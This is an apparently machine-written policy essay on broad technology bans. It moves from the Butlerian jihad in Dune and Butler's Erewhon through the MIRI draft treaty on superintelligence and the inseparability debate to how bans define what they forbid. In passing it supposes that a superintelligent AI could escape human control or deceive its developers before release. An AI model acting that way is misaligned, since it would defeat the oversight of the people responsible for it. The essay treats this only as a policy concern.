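# Broad bans on technology: the Butlerian-jihad analogy and the spillover onto chips, medicine and genetics

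## The Butlerian jihad and the terms of the debate

The Butlerian jihad is a fictional revolt in which humanity destroys its computers and forbids anyone to build them again. The American novelist Frank Herbert placed it in the remote past of *Dune* (1965). People who want governments to stop the development of artificial intelligence have since borrowed the name, and so have people who think that a terrible idea. Both camps usually use it to mean a broad ban, which prohibits a whole technology or field of research rather than particular uses or products. Whoever writes such a ban has to specify which machines it forbids, and the ban tends to affect people who never wanted the dangerous ones. Both difficulties appear in the fiction of Samuel Butler, who wrote about a century before Herbert and from whom the jihad probably takes its name.

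### Butler's letter and the washerwomen's mangle

Samuel Butler was an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand in the early 1860s. On June 13, 1863, the Press newspaper in Christchurch printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the reasoning of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. He argued that people were building their own successors and giving them a little more self-regulating power every day. Eventually, he predicted, machines would keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs. The closing lines, which the German games site MeinMMO quotes in *Vor 163 Jahren sagte ein Schafzüchter die Gefahren durch KI voraus*, call for a war to the death to destroy every machine, without exception. To anyone who called this impossible, Butler replied that if people can no longer do without machines, their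 servitude has already begun.

The letter was the starting point for *Erewhon* (1872), Butler's satire about a traveller who finds a country without modern machinery. In a later preface, Butler recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the Erewhonians once fought a civil war over an anti-machine tract, whose author gradually abandons the letter's demand for no exceptions. As David Gillott (2011) recounts in *Death by Mangle*, the tract's author first wants to destroy all machines, then concedes that humanity would die out in six weeks without any, and finally agrees with his opponents to destroy only the inventions of the preceding 271 years, which leaves more primitive machines in use.

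The 271-year limit was a bargain over one household appliance, a kind of mangle that washerwomen used to press linen between rollers. The two parties argued for several years over whether to save it, then ruled it dangerous and set the limit just far enough back to condemn it. Age appeals as a rule because it is easy to check, but it is only loosely connected to what the tract's author feared, which was the capacity of machines to develop. An age cut-off will therefore condemn harmless devices and may spare worrying ones. Any other convenient measure would run into similar borderline cases.

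Gillott found that Victorian periodicals and novels repeatedly described the mangle as a machine that let poor people earn a living from other households' washing and stay out of the workhouse. One of George Eliot's characters loses her independence when she has to sell hers. Gillott reads the mangle episode in *Erewhon* as a comment on the New Poor Law of 1834 and, more speculatively, as a eugenic fantasy in which the weak lose their means of support. The first reading is more secure. The Erewhonians did not go to war over washerwomen, so the washerwomen's lost work is what policy writers would call spillover, meaning harmless or useful activity that a restriction stops, delays or makes more expensive although it was not the target.

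### The ban in *Dune*

Herbert's novels mention the jihad only in passing, as SlashFilm notes in *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe*, so readers have to piece together its terms from scattered remarks and the glossary in the first book. The revolt took place some ten thousand years before the story. Its chief commandment survives in scripture as "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Spaceships, aircraft and energy shields remain legal. SlashFilm takes the forbidden "thinking machine" to be one with sentience and autonomy, but Herbert's glossary lists ordinary computers beside thinking machines and conscious robots. On that wording, the ban covers ordinary computers as well as anything that might plausibly have a mind. The commandment itself forbids only machines that resemble a human mind, and Herbert never says how close the resemblance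 has to be.

Two societies in the novels profit from that vagueness. The planet Ix is a centre of machine-building that, according to the glossary, escaped the more severe effects of the jihad. In the later books its engineers sell devices that are borderline under the commandment, and eventually a machine that can navigate a starship. The Tleilaxu engineer living bodies instead. They grow living copies of dead people from their cells, and they produce shape-shifting servants whose loyalty is part of their genetic design. Both are cases of leakage, meaning dangerous activity that continues despite a restriction because it moves, hides or falls outside the definition, although whether the Tleilaxu trade counts as dangerous depends on what one thinks the jihad was for.

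*Dune* contains a second prohibition, which restricts how a technology is used but does not ban the technology itself. The Great Convention forbids the noble houses to use nuclear weapons against humans, on pain of the destruction of their planet, but lets them keep their stockpiles. Late in the first novel, the hero, Paul Atreides, blasts a pass through a mountain range with a nuclear device and claims to have kept the law because he aimed at rock. A rule about uses burdens owners of the technology less than a ban would, but it invites this kind of legal argument.

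Computing did not stop being useful when it became a crime. Herbert's societies train people called Mentats to calculate and analyse at the level of a computer. The Navigators of the Spacing Guild steer starships with the foresight they get from spice, a drug that for most of the series comes from a single desert planet. A sisterhood, the Bene Gesserit, runs a breeding programme over many generations to produce a human with powers no machine could be allowed to have. The substitutes carry costs of their own: the Guild has a monopoly on travel, whoever holds the desert planet holds the economy, and the ambition to build a better mind has moved into human heredity. (How a real ban on AI would bear on genetic enhancement is a separate matter, and turns on law and laboratory practice more than on Herbert.)

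Retellings often omit Herbert's reason for the revolt. As Popular Science explains in *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI*, people had come to rely so heavily on machines that those who designed and controlled them became a ruling class. A character in the first novel tells Paul that men handed over their thinking to machines in the hope of freedom, but this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". The better-known story, in which robots enslave humanity, comes from the prequels that Herbert's son Brian wrote with Kevin J. Anderson from 1999 onwards. In *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a computer network called Omnius rules most of the inhabited worlds, a robot kills Serena Butler's young son, and the rebels win their first victory by destroying the Earth with nuclear weapons. Later writers mix the two versions. Indulgexpress, in *Did Dune Author Frank Herbert predict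 the AI boom*, credits Herbert with a warning about dependence, then a few lines later describes a rebellion against machines that had taken over humanity.

The difference matters for drawing policy from the books, because the two motives justify different bans. If the danger is rule by the owners of machines, closing most laboratories and licensing a few could make things worse by concentrating ownership further. That scheme may look safer if the danger is the machine itself, since ownership then hardly matters and a few projects can be watched closely. The father's version would also be an objection to much AI that never becomes especially clever, so long as enough people depend on it.

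The name "Butlerian jihad" has two explanations. In the Dune prequels it honours Serena Butler. Many readers assume that in Frank Herbert's own novels it refers to Samuel Butler, and Plough's *Maniacal Visions* states this as fact, but MeinMMO says no official connection exists. The reference is likely, because Butler's *Erewhon* also describes a society that rose against its machines and then lived for centuries without them.

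### From the novel into arguments about AI

The best-known use of the phrase in AI policy is "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI", an essay that the American neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel published on June 30, 2021. Its subtitle proposed banning AI research by treating it like human-animal hybrids. Hoel held that a machine with a general, human-like mind would be an abomination, wrong to make however useful it might be. This differs from the usual argument over costs and benefits. He distinguished such "strong" AI from narrow systems, and he thought that GPT-3, then the leading language model, was not yet strong AI, though it might be getting close.

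His rule for telling them apart survives in a reply by the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries, *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* (2021). A company that wants to build an AI would first have to show that the system cannot do certain things or pass certain general tests, that it is specialised in some fundamental way, and that it is not conscious as humans are. Read strictly, the specialisation requirement would ban the general-purpose assistants that companies now sell, whether or not anyone thinks they are conscious.

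De Vries's best objection is that a test for forbidden abilities may not work in practice. A regulator may be unable to remove those abilities without also removing the ones people want from the system. And the only way to learn whether a system can pass the test is to build it first. He asked whether the regulator should then destroy the system or keep it anyway. No reliable test for machine consciousness existed, so in his view only a ban on all AI research would give certainty, and he thought such a ban had practically no chance. He also cited the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who wanted to make AI systems accountable by giving them the ability to report on their own internal states. De Vries regarded that ability as one of the main functions of consciousness. A law that requires machines to explain themselves might therefore push developers towards the property that Hoel wanted to forbid.

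De Vries's estimate of the lost benefits is weaker. He guessed that self-driving cars would prevent a tenth of the roughly 1.35 million road deaths a year, or 135,000. But a self-driving car is about as specialised as an AI system can be, and Hoel's rule seems to allow it. The deaths count against his ban only if the ban cannot separate general from specialised AI in practice. De Vries also predicted that some states, North Korea first among them, would refuse to sign and would try to get ahead. This prediction of leakage applies to narrow bans as much as to broad ones.

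In another essay, *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, Hoel listed genetic engineering and tampering with the brain alongside AI as technologies whose worst excesses humanity should stop. Someone who wants above all to keep humans human has a reason to extend restrictions from chips to genetics that someone worried only about runaway software does not have.

Other writers focused on the violence the phrase implies. The Chilean novelist Benjamín Labatut opened *The Gods of Logic* (2024), an essay in Harper's, by wondering whether the jihad killed millions, billions or trillions, then reminded the reader that it never happened. James Poulos, the editor at large of Blaze Media, had heard people assume that he supported such a jihad, and he wrote *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* in The Blaze to say that he did not. He argues that holy war is a bad model even for dealing with AI that is far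 out of control, because people who think their struggle is existential come to regard any means as sacred. He points to five centuries of Western religious and ideological slaughter, and to talk of air strikes on data centres. He would rather see people freely press the "off" button. Poulos objects to how AI would be stopped but says little about how much of it should stop. The burning of the Earth, which he calls probably the most important detail in the story, comes from the prequels.

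By 2026 the phrase had become common shorthand, at times half in jest. OffGuardian's *Butlerian Jihad When?* (2026), a video post on an activist website, asked in May whether the coming uprising over AI would be a Butlerian jihad, a neo-Luddite movement or something else, but it shows little more than that the phrase was in use. In a slide headed *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, which cites papers from 2026, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft likened AI to recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and called it too dangerous to let loose. As a remedy he linked to a fan encyclopaedia's page on the jihad, then suggested that perhaps some research would do. Asilomar is a very different model from the jihad, because the biologists who met there, in California, in 1975 did so to agree on conditions under which gene-splicing experiments could continue.

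### What the fiction can and cannot show

The stories illustrate some of the problems with broad bans. In Butler's, a ban without exceptions leads to haggling over exceptions. In Herbert's, demand for the forbidden technology remains, so some of it moves to Ix and people replace the rest with drugs, training and breeding. Someone drafting a real prohibition could usefully ask which technologies will provoke disputes like the one over Butler's mangle.

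The ban in *Dune* holds for ten thousand years because Herbert's plot depends on it. Popular Science calls the jihad a clever way for him to avoid the question of far-future AI and write about power and society. The novel is not evidence of whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, or of how closing one would affect a hospital. Butler seems to have seen the risk of arguing from analogy. In a preface to *Erewhon*, he denied that his machine chapters mocked Darwin and hinted that they illustrated "the specious misuse of analogy" in another author's book.

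The analogy also makes most current proposals look broader than they are. Erewhonians and jihadis smashed machines already in use, while present-day campaigners mainly want to prevent systems that do not exist yet. One unusually detailed plan is the MIRI draft agreement, a model treaty that Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prevent superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and his colleagues mainly fear that such systems would escape human control, though they also worry about the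 concentration of power. They write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The draft is useful for studying broad bans because its articles, numerical limits and inspection scheme are detailed enough for critics to check against real factories and laboratories.

The draft is a moratorium, a halt that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. The conditions might include years of success in solving alignment problems, the problems of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the draft allows for this taking decades. A public statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, used the word "prohibition" for a similar proposal, which would bar superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. Neither text calls for full relinquishment, a lasting decision to do without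 the technology. The draft also contains carve-outs, exceptions for named uses such as self-driving cars, so at least on paper it would not put De Vries's 135,000 lives at risk.

The draft caps the number of FLOPs used to train a new model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total measures the size of a training run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, or four million billion billion. The draft enforces the cap by tracking AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which are designed mainly for training and running AI models. The rationale is that frontier training needs thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors can find them and monitor their use.

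An inspector who counts chips learns little about what they are used for. AI chips are dual use, meaning they can serve both harmful and beneficial ends, and much the same is true of the methods for training models. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan forgoes some beneficial AI, and they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They nevertheless hope that theirs can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if they must be somewhat broad within the field. Dual use is the main reason to doubt that the spillover would be so small.

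## Can harmful technology be given up without the useful kind?

People who doubt that a ban on AI could stay narrow often rely on a more general idea about technology, the inseparability claim. According to this claim, useful fields depend on the same science, tools and industry as dangerous ones, so a lasting ban on the dangerous ones must spread to the rest. The dual use of AI chips is one instance. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

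1. Useful fields, including medicine, draw on the same science, tools and industry as dangerous technologies.
2. Nobody can reliably withhold those shared inputs from dangerous work while leaving them available for useful work.
3. If the shared inputs stay available, somebody will sooner or later build the dangerous technology.
4. Therefore a ban that lasts has to restrict the shared inputs for everyone, and the useful fields lose them too.

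The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The writers who made the argument famous put it slightly differently, and most of them accept only part of it.

### What medicine shares with everything else

The bluntest version of the argument is in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley and the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23 between 1978 and 1995 with bombs he posted to scientists and leaders of technology companies. He threatened to intensify the killings unless newspapers printed his text, and The Washington Post (1995) did so. His crimes lend the argument no weight, but it deserves testing because writers who found him abhorrent have accepted part of it.

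Kaczynski argued that industrial society could not be reformed. He wrote that modern technology is "a unified system in which all parts are dependent on one ...", so people cannot discard the bad parts and keep the good ones. He used medicine as his example, arguing that medical research needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and that advanced treatment needs expensive equipment that only a rich and technologically progressive society can supply. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was far more hopeful about technology, quoted this passage in *Promise + Peril* (2000) and agreed that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled.

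Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and for medicine it is plainly true. Medicine depends on chemistry and computing, but those fields do not depend on every product people make with them, so the example proves less than Kaczynski thought. Chemists can stop making nerve gas without losing the chemistry behind antibiotics. How much a ban harms medicine therefore depends on how medicine is connected to the banned technology. If doctors or medical researchers use the technology, the ban takes a tool away from them. If medicine and the technology only share suppliers, the harm depends on what enforcers do to those suppliers. AI is connected to medicine in both ways, since medical researchers use AI models and also need the kinds of chips used to train them.

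Kaczynski also argued that medical progress would lead to genetic engineering. A cure for diabetes, he wrote, would let people with a hereditary tendency to the disease survive and have children as readily as anyone else. The genes would spread, and the only remedy would be eugenics or extensive genetic engineering. The biological argument is weak, because selection of this kind takes many generations, and the better the treatment, the less harm the spreading genes do. His argument about ethical codes is stronger. He thought that no code could confine genetic engineering to a minor role, because most people would regard many of its uses, such as eliminating disease, as obviously good. Anyone who wants to permit some genetic engineering and forbid the rest has to resist pressure from patients, who get more public sympathy than weapons makers.

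### Telling dangerous work from useful work

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because two activities can share an input and still look quite different to an inspector. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a good example in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), although he was more worried about cases where the two look alike.

Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He worried that someone could release an engineered plague, that tiny machines could multiply until they destroyed the biosphere, or that robots could replace humanity. He concluded that defensive shields against these threats would be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. He saw only one realistic option, relinquishment, which he described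 as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy wrote that the harder it is to tell relinquished activities from legitimate ones, the harder such a policy is to verify. He thought the problem had been simpler in 1945 because the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable, even though they rest on the same physics. Governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories, and inspectors could detect bomb tests and measure radioactivity. He saw no such clear division in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because companies were developing all of them for sale. His essay therefore counts against premise 2 as a general law but supports it for the technologies that worried him most.

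Joy expected enforcement to resemble the controls on biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. It would cover computer networks as well as buildings, and it would rely on scientists having the courage to report violations. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons and by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the convention has no inspection system, so it offers little guidance on how to verify compliance.

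It is hard to tell how much Joy wanted to give up. He described his main worry about genetic engineering as a narrow one, the power to create a "White Plague" (the title of a Frank Herbert novel about a man-made disease), and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. But a limit on kinds of knowledge would restrict much more than a ban on making plagues would, because engineering the rice and engineering a pathogen use some of the same knowledge about moving genes between organisms.

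Kurzweil read Joy's essay as a call to abandon whole fields. He agreed with Joy about the dangers and thought some relinquishment was right, but asked how broad it should be. Broad relinquishment gives up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, or, as Kaczynski wanted, all modern technology. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling every bioengineered treatment because somebody might misuse the same methods. Fine-grained relinquishment gives up only selected dangerous parts of a field. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded. Under it, engineers would not develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

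A stricter rule would also forbid self-copying devices that contain their own copying instructions. In the "broadcast architecture", designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device must get its instructions from a secure central server before it can make a copy, so copying stops if the server withholds them. Rules like these ban a feature that designers can leave out and inspectors can look for, while research on, say, tiny medical devices continues.

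Kurzweil told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2003 that the guidelines would probably prevent accidents but that a determined opponent could get round them. An engineer could give a device enough memory to store the full instructions and pass them to its copies. Encrypting the instructions would help only until someone broke the protection, as people had easily done with music files. He also said that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions in their genes. That rule therefore cannot be applied to biotechnology, which he considered the most immediate danger.

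Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science rejected relinquishment for a different reason. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a published exchange of letters, he argued that people have been unable to judge where technologies are headed, and so should not give one up based on reasoning alone. If he was right, fine-grained bans are hard to design too, because somebody has to identify the dangerous part in advance. Kurzweil thought people could see the danger of letting every college biotechnology laboratory create self-replicating pathogens without foreseeing every use of the technology. That is a good answer for pathogens, whose effects doctors already know, but it is less convincing for AI systems that nobody has built, because a regulator may not know which abilities to look for.

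Dertouzos added that the ratio of good to evil uses of technology stays fairly constant, because it follows the ratio of good to evil people. He compared technology to an axe, which people can use to build a house or kill an enemy. But even if the ratio is constant, one murderer can do far more damage with a pathogen than with an axe.

Premise 2 is also empirical. Whether it is true depends on the technology, and the answer can change over time as new instruments or inspection methods make it possible to distinguish activities that used to look alike.

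### Whether somebody builds it anyway

Kaczynski supported something like premise 3 with what he called principles of history. He wrote that a small change to a long-term trend soon disappears, while a change large enough to last alters the whole society in ways nobody can predict. He concluded that reform was hopeless and revolution necessary, although by his own principles he could not know what the revolution would produce. He also described the principles as rules of thumb with exceptions, so they are too weak to show that every narrow ban must fail.

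Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller components throughout industry, and that many separate projects pursue it for different purposes. If law-abiding researchers gave up the field, he argued, the work would continue underground and terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. Reason, an American magazine, reported that he dismissed Joy's call as "totalitarian" at a nanotechnology conference and said that nobody could control the thousands of researchers and companies involved. Max More's reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), also warned of authoritarian control. But Kurzweil's own list of protections includes computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, so he and Joy differ over how much state control to accept and what to use it for.

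In his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Kurzweil added that giving up broad areas of knowledge would be the surest way to prevent people from developing defences. He said programmers had largely contained computer viruses because responsible people had the necessary knowledge. He also pointed out that a terrorist who makes a pathogen does not need approval from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, whereas scientists working on a defence have to follow its rules. His argument is a serious objection to broad bans, but a fine-grained ban can partly avoid it by leaving defensive research legal.

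The argument that a ban would drive work underground is less persuasive. Kurzweil wrote that development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but a hidden project would still face shortages of money, staff and suppliers. These shortages would hinder some technologies more than others. A small group might be able to develop a harmful technology in one biology laboratory, but it would struggle to obtain the chips and electricity to train a frontier AI model. Terrorists would ignore a fine-grained ban as readily as a broad one, so their existence is not in itself a reason to prefer either.

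The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated premise 3 more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Basic capabilities are the things that a technology enables people to do. Even if governments withhold money from one line of research, other research can lead indirectly to the same capability, or better instruments and understanding can make the neglected research so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

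If Bostrom's conjecture is true, a permanent ban on an important capability can work only if research in general stops, which is close to what Kaczynski believed. Bostrom did not claim to have proved the conjecture, and he named two ways it could be false. Some capability might remain too difficult however long people worked on it, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent narrow ban that held would be an example of the second. Anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that such bans must fail is therefore assuming what they need to prove.

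The conjecture also has no time limit. A ban that has held for fifty years does not refute it, because the technology may still arrive later. Premise 3 is empirical in principle, but historians cannot settle it in this open-ended form. They can settle more modest questions, such as how long past prohibitions lasted and what ended them.

Even if every important capability arrives eventually, people may be able to influence the order. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom warned that accelerating technological progress might be bringing humankind to a critical phase, in which its whole future depends on how it handles technologies such as machine intelligence. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. For example, it would be better to have drugs that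 work against many viruses before it becomes easy to engineer new viruses. Kurzweil's request that Congress hasten the development of antiviral drugs fits this policy, whatever he thought of slowing down dangerous technologies.

Differential development works only if harmful and useful technology can be at least partly separated. If every advance in antiviral drugs helped the makers of viruses equally, a government could not develop defences ahead of threats. But it can tolerate some leakage if defences improve faster than threats, whereas a permanent ban on something as destructive as an engineered plague might fail through a single leak.

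### The case for a narrow ban on AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the world to stop building towards superintelligence, and they argue that this would not mean giving up much else. They make this case in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starting with the many technologies that governments already restrict. Private companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States strictly regulates drugs, medical devices, house building and pest control, and every state requires hair stylists to pass a licensing exam.

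They think most people would not feel the effects of a ban on advanced AI research, since few people own dozens of top-of-the-line AI chips. Today's chatbots and the self-driving car industry could continue. They also favour exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They concede that the public would miss out on the benefits of systems somewhat more capable than today's but not yet capable enough to kill everyone. If the ban would slow the world down too much, they recommend speeding up other fields. Governments could let people build more nuclear power plants, and biochemists could do more experiments on making people healthier, stronger and smarter, though none on deadly viruses.

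The list of regulated industries shows that governments can slow a technology down, but it is weaker evidence that they can stop one everywhere. A licensing exam for hair stylists does not stop people from getting haircuts, and drug regulators exist partly to approve good drugs. Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel, because governments control that one dangerous step within a useful industry.

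Some of the examples also suggest that a ban might not stay narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the FDA kills far more people by delaying or preventing new drugs than it saves by keeping dangerous ones off the market. They also believe that onerous regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They give no figures for either claim, but if they are right, both are cases of large spillover from rules that were supposed to let the useful activity continue.

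Their most helpful point is that governments would have to make sure nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable AI, so the range of permitted activities would depend on what inspectors could check. Better methods of checking would allow more activities to continue, while poor ones would force even people who want a narrow ban to close down work they consider harmless. On this account, premise 2 is partly a question of engineering. More precise rules also have a drawback, because inspectors have to know more about each user to enforce them. Inspectors can enforce a ban on all large data centres mainly by finding the buildings, but to enforce a rule that allows research on proteins and forbids training general-purpose models, they need to know what the machines inside are computing.

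The advice to speed up biology depends on the same kind of separation. Biochemists would have to make rapid progress without the AI systems that the ban would prevent, and regulators would have to keep experiments on deadly viruses apart from experiments on human health. The advice also would not please everyone who wants to restrict AI. Erik Hoel, who is wary of genetic engineering too, might well object to biochemists making people smarter.

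### Why a temporary halt needs less separation

The inseparability claim applies to lasting bans. A ten-year moratorium only has to keep the dangerous technology out of reach for that long while everyone else goes on using the shared inputs. The completion conjecture is consistent with this, since it allows that policy can affect how soon a capability arrives. Kaczynski's belief that small reforms soon fade is an objection only if the moratorium fades before the ten years are over.

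A long moratorium is harder to keep narrow because the shared inputs improve in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden AI project needs 100,000 chips today and that progress in chips and training methods halves the number every two years. The project would need 3,125 chips after ten years and about three after thirty. Inspectors who began by watching a few enormous data centres would eventually have to watch small offices, or governments would have to slow the progress itself, which would hold back everyone else who buys chips or researches training methods. The spillover therefore grows with the length of the halt. This is a difficulty for the MIRI draft agreement, whose halt could last decades.

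## How a ban says what it forbids

Some spillover comes from a ban's wording, regardless of how long the ban lasts or how well inspectors enforce it. In the 1970s, several early bans on fetal tissue research also stopped research on embryos because they defined a fetus as the product of conception, which begins with a fertilised egg. The American lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo gave this example at a 2025 workshop, published in the National Academies' proceedings *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). She said early bans on human cloning had a similar fault. Legislators in the 1990s were worried about cloned babies, but their definitions often covered pure laboratory work.

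A drafter can define what a ban forbids by the purpose of the work, a property of the finished product, a measurable input, or how people use the product. Bans often combine these methods, and each method has its own typical mistakes.

### Purpose

Some opponents of advanced AI have considered a ban on research intended to produce general AI, meaning programs at least as capable as people at all mental tasks. Such a ban would still allow a hospital to train a program to read X-rays. Courts would have to judge what researchers intended, but they routinely judge intent, for instance when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. The ban might also slow the field without much enforcement, since most researchers want to publish their work and be respected for it.

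A company could get round a purpose test by describing the same system as an assistant for scientists. The test also misses people who build something dangerous without meaning to. An international protocol on blinding lasers, for example, prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for banning a technology in advance, but they note that it does not stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. They think a ban on superintelligence has to prevent accidents too, because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

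A purpose test can also penalise people for boasting. A university group might describe a small, harmless experiment as a step towards general intelligence to help win a grant.

Under the MIRI draft agreement, the parties presume that developers who exceed its training limits without authorisation are trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors therefore need to measure only the training run and don't have to prove what the developers intended. But the same presumption would apply to a careless company with a harmless model and to a secret weapons project.

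### A property of the finished thing

The draft's definition of superintelligence, by contrast, describes what the system could do. It covers any AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A ban based on this definition alone would cause almost no spillover, because no hospital or business needs a system with that ability.

Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to kill everyone. Jetse de Vries objected to Erik Hoel's rule because a regulator would have to let someone build a system before finding out whether it was legal, and this objection is much more serious when the forbidden ability is killing everyone. A ban defined by that ability would also miss a weaker system that could automate AI research and so help its owners build a stronger one. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training according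 to what the trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. They therefore forbid activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and use the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability.

Scher and colleagues' definition of ordinary AI has the opposite fault. It includes computer systems that perform tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". They admit this may be too broad and say a final version should clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. But they do not want to restrict the definition to today's machine learning, because researchers might then pursue superintelligence by a method the text did not mention.

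### A measurable input

A ban on measurable inputs, such as a listed substance or the number of FLOPs in a training run, is easier to apply consistently because inspectors can weigh a chemical or count chips without asking what anyone intends. Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over vague wording. In 1974, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

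A rule that limits an input also restricts people who use it harmlessly. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas, but manufacturers also use it in inks and dyes. The rule doesn't cover anyone who finds a substitute, stays just under the limit or learns to do more with less. A list of chemicals also omits any that chemists invent after governments agree on the list.

### Use

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, banned eight practices when it was adopted in 2024. They include manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025. They leave most of the underlying technology legal, so a company that may not use emotion recognition on its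 staff can still sell the software to a market researcher, subject to the Act's other rules.

A rule that bans a particular use of a technology can still forbid harmless cases. A language school that used software to detect when students were confused would probably break the rule on emotion recognition, even if the students liked the software.

The larger gap is in research. The Act exempts AI systems and models that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A ban on use works when someone has to deploy the technology to do the damage, so these exemptions make sense for social scoring, where the harm comes from scoring real citizens. They would not suit a ban on superintelligence, because people who fear such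 a system think it could escape or deceive its developers before they sell anything.

### How spillover trades against leakage

As an invented example, suppose a country has 10,000 research projects in some field, of which 50 are dangerous, and a rule stops 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones. The rule would stop 45 of the 50 dangerous projects and about 498 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve of the projects it stopped would be dangerous.

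That ratio is poor because dangerous projects are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 projects were dangerous, the same rule would stop 450 dangerous projects and 475 harmless ones. To estimate how much spillover a test will cause, a drafter needs to know how common dangerous projects are as well as how accurate the test is.

A wider definition covers more of the dangerous projects but also more of the harmless ones. Here the strict rule covers 98% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the harmless ones, while the loose rule covers 60% of the dangerous projects and 1% of the harmless ones.

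| Rule (invented numbers) | Dangerous projects stopped | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 20 | about 100 |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | about 498 |
| Strict | 49 | 1 | 1,990 |

Going from the loose rule to the middle one stops 15 more dangerous projects and blocks about 27 harmless projects for each. Going from the middle rule to the strict one stops only four more and blocks about 373 harmless projects for each. Whether the strict rule is worth it depends on how much damage one dangerous project can do. Blocking 373 harmless projects looks absurd if it prevents a local accident, but it is a small loss if the dangerous project could kill everyone. Even the strict rule still misses one dangerous project.

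The example optimistically assumes that the dangerous projects stay as they are. Their owners can read the rule and redesign the work to avoid it, and the best-funded ones will probably do this most successfully. The five projects that the middle rule misses may well be the ones that mattered most.

A government can reduce the spillover by using a crude rule to decide which projects to examine and a finer one to decide which to stop. Suppose reviewers examine the 543 projects that the middle rule catches, clear nine in ten of the harmless ones, and wrongly clear one dangerous one. The government then stops 44 dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones. The other harmless projects lose some time and privacy but can continue. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats most of the chemical industry roughly this way.

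### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has almost every country as a member, is the most developed scheme for banning the harmful side of a dual-use industry. Its aims include free trade in chemicals, according to the text on PacLII, a Pacific Islands legal database, so the negotiators were already considering spillover when they wrote it.

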